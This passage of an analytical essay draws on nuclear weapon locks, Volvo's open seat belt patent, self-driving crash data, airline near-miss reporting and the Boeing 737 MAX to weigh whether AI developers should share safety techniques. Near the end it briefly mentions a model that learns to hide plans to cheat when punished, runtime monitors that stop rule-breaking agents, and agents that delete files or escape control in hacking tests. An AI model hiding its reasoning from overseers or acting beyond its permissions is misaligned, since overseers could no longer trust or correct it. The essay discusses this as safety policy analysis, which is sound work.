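The United States was less willing to share the technology with China and Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Clinton administration refused to share it with China in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. American officials debated helping Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many government nuclear experts were in favour because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department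 and elsewhere objected that sharing the technology would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty could explain the refusal to Pakistan, which tested its first weapon after the 1967 cut-off, but not the refusal to China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-armed state. The worry about revealing American designs applied to both countries. Pakistan, for its part, worried that American parts might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable its weapons. Even a sincere offer of safety technology can fail if the recipient has to trust a device it can't fully inspect.

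Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares several of these decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He explains them largely by how complex the technology was. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but a complex method also requires practical know-how, which engineers pick up by working together. Sharing that takes long contact between scientists who trust each other.

The history of the locks fits this explanation. The first ones were added to finished weapons, but Wiesner also urged the government to build a better lock into the electronics of every future weapon. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to removing someone's tonsils from the wrong end. A lock built that deeply into a weapon is safer, but an engineer can hardly teach a foreign colleague to build one without discussing the warhead around it.

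American scientists found a partial way around this problem when they helped France in the 1970s. French scientists described what they were trying, and the Americans told them whether they were on the wrong track, a practice the political scientist Richard Ullman called "negative guidance". This let the French avoid dead ends without seeing an American design.

Contact between scientists can also outlast official cooperation. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, but experts from both countries met there in July 2026, according to NTI, a nonprofit that helped organise the meeting.

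Nobody knows how much danger the refusals caused. Pakistan says it developed its own coded locks, which outsiders can't inspect, and no country is known to have suffered an unauthorised nuclear explosion, with or without American help. Locks might also encourage a country to take more risk, because a government that stores its warheads in pieces for fear of theft may feel safe enough to assemble them once they have locks.

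### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed a seat belt that crosses the chest and hips, and the company put it in its cars in 1959. The usual belt then fastened over the abdomen and could cause severe internal injuries in a fast crash, according to History.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*. Volvo let other carmakers use the design without paying. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* cites an estimate that this decision has saved more than a million lives.

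Volvo gave up royalties by opening its seat belt patent, but they may not have been large. Another type of three-point belt already existed, and it was uncertain whether Bohlin would get a patent, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. A rival facing a high fee could have challenged the patent or designed around it. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* credits the open patent with establishing Volvo as a leader in safety. An AI developer that withholds a technique to protect its reputation assumes that customers reward exclusive safety more than generosity, but Volvo did well by sharing its design.

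The million lives were saved by seat belts in general, and Volvo's waiver is responsible for only part of that. The American patent dates from July 1962 and would have expired in 1979 anyway, since patents then lasted 17 years. Governments also deserve much of the credit. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* notes that belts became standard in new American cars in 1968 because a federal rule required them. Even then, only about 14% of Americans wore one in the early 1980s, before states began to make it compulsory. The waiver probably brought better belts to other companies' cars sooner, but there is no good estimate of how much sooner.

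A patent makes a design public but restricts who may use it, so Volvo was giving its rivals permission to use a seat belt design they could already read about. By contrast, an AI company that keeps an alignment technique secret withholds the knowledge itself.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have mostly kept their crash data to themselves. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people, each at a different organisation, who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. None reported using such records from outside their organisation to design their vehicles.

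The interviewees all saw the benefits of sharing data. One complained that companies' cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. The interviewees also thought that companies could overcome the usual practical objections. For example, most already blurred faces to protect privacy, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be partly an excuse.

The main obstacle to sharing crash data was what a rival could learn from it. Crash records can reveal how a company defines danger, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where those systems fail, and who might be legally responsible for an accident. To find serious collisions in a huge amount of video, one interviewee's team looked for people lying on the ground, a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor could copy this method as soon as it saw how the team had labelled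 its data.

Finding these events is also expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem with it is the first to reach the market. Safety is a large part of what these companies sell, since a car that can't avoid cyclists isn't ready for customers. A company that shares its safety knowledge therefore also gives competitors its progress on the product, which wasn't true when Volvo shared its seat belt design.

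The study is good evidence of how insiders explain the secrecy, but not of how many crashes it causes. The researchers interviewed only twelve people, whom they found through professional contacts, so the sample can't represent the industry. The study's nearest measure of harm is an earlier experiment it cites, in which object-detection programs trained on too few unusual road scenes found only 12.8% of objects on average. A company could also fill such gaps in its training data with its own driving or with simulations.

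Legal duties to report have produced little useful data. The forms companies file in the United States give at most general figures such as crashes per mile, and companies rarely add more than the rules require. A company that does report may still leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators.

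Some companies are trying to share what they learn without sharing their data. In federated learning, a model is passed from company to company and trained on each one's data in turn, so every company gets a better model without seeing the others' files. An interviewee whose company was building such a system said it had improved some medical algorithms by 30 to 40%. Sandhaus and colleagues also propose a shared simulator containing dangerous road situations. A company could add a situation its car had failed to handle without revealing how it fixed the car.

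### How airlines came to share near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

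This is about the closest historical parallel to the case of developers A and B. United knew something that could have prevented another company's disaster, and sharing it would have taken almost no money or effort. The information stayed inside United because nobody had the job of passing it on, and nobody seems to have withheld it for advantage. Much alignment research may also go unpublished because nobody has the job of sharing it.

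In 1976 the US government set up a reporting system to close this gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, doesn't run the system. It generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. Sandhaus and colleagues identify this protection from punishment, standard formats and clear rules about who manages the data as strengths that the self-driving car industry lacks.

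Flying has become far safer since then. Reporting probably helped, but so did better engines, better training and a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. The FAA made the device compulsory for large airliners shortly after the TWA crash. A pilot who reports a near miss also reveals little that rival airlines could use, since airlines compete on fares and routes and often fly the same types of aircraft.

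### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Despite decades of incident reporting, two of the planes then crashed less than five months apart. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

In 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided to put new engines on the 737 instead when American Airlines agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets in 2011. The larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the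 pilots tried to bring it back up.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this result. It also withheld crucial information from airlines and pilots, including the existence of MCAS, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports.

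Boeing had a competitive reason to stay silent about MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and being able to offer that was one of the MAX's advantages over the Airbus. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators demanded such training, and a full account of MCAS might have led regulators to demand it. Managers also put countdown clocks in conference rooms, which Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, took as a sign that deadlines came before safety.

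Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary from September 2026, uses the case as a precedent for AI and blames Boeing's concealment on the pressure to catch up with Airbus. That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the House investigators found several causes. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020), that no single failure or mismanaged event had caused the crashes. Boeing's engineers had also made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and the FAA had supervised the company poorly. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). However, Boeing itself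 admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Telling the regulator would not have been enough by itself. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came four months after the first. Meanwhile, American pilots had sent complaints about the MAX to NASA's reporting system, including one from a captain who found the flight manual badly inadequate. Before the first crash, pilots did not know the software existed, so they could hardly have reported a fault in it.

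### How far the comparison with AI holds

Three questions help decide which of these cases resemble AI: whether others can use the safety knowledge without also gaining a valuable capability, whether outsiders can check that a company or country uses that knowledge, and whether one actor's accident harms its rivals.

| | Separate from capability? | Can outsiders check its use? | Does an accident harm rivals? |
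|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks | The idea is, a built-in lock much less so | Hardly | Yes, if a weapon explodes |
| Three-point belt | Yes | Yes, by looking in the car | Hardly |
| Self-driving crash data | Only partly | Only partly | Somewhat, through public distrust |
| Airline near misses | Mostly | Partly | Somewhat, through fear of flying |
| Facts about MCAS | Mostly | Only with Boeing's records | No, Airbus gained |
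| Alignment technique | Depends on the technique | Only partly | Yes in a catastrophe, perhaps not otherwise |

A program that watches an AI agent and stops it when it breaks a rule resembles the first nuclear locks. Because the program sits outside the model, a developer can explain it without revealing how the model was trained. A training method that makes an agent both honest and persistent is more like crash data or a built-in lock, because explaining it gives a rival part of the product. The nuclear case suggests that this dual-use problem may get worse as developers build safety more deeply into their systems. A developer that wants to help its rivals without giving away much of its product should probably share its safety ideas early.

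Negative guidance could work for AI too. OpenAI found that punishing a model for planning to cheat can teach it to hide the plan. Other developers can use this finding to avoid that mistake, but it doesn't show them how to build a stronger model.

Checking how an AI model was trained is harder than checking that a car has seat belts. An outsider can test how a released model behaves, but can't tell from its answers which training methods the developer used. The 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving the checks to the company. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and JURIST lists their conflicts of interest among the main factors in the House report on the crashes. Unlike those employees, the evaluators now embedded in AI companies are at least outsiders.

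The size of the accident matters most for the third question. The risk of a catastrophe gives AI developers the same selfish reason to share that the United States had during the Cold War. Smaller failures can benefit a company's rivals. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, and in 2019 Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing. An AI company might win customers when a rival's agent deletes files or attacks another firm, unless the failure frightens customers and lawmakers away from AI in general. Developers therefore have the weakest reason to help each other with ordinary failures, even though these could teach them how to prevent a disaster.

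AI companies could copy incident reporting more easily than aviation's other practices, because a report can describe what went wrong without revealing the technique that fixed it. Anonymity would be a problem, because while NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and rivals could easily guess which of them had lost control of an agent during a hacking test. An AI incident reporting system would therefore have to rely more on protection from punishment than on anonymity. It could also take reports from individual employees, as NASA's does from pilots, so that executives couldn't keep a near miss secret.
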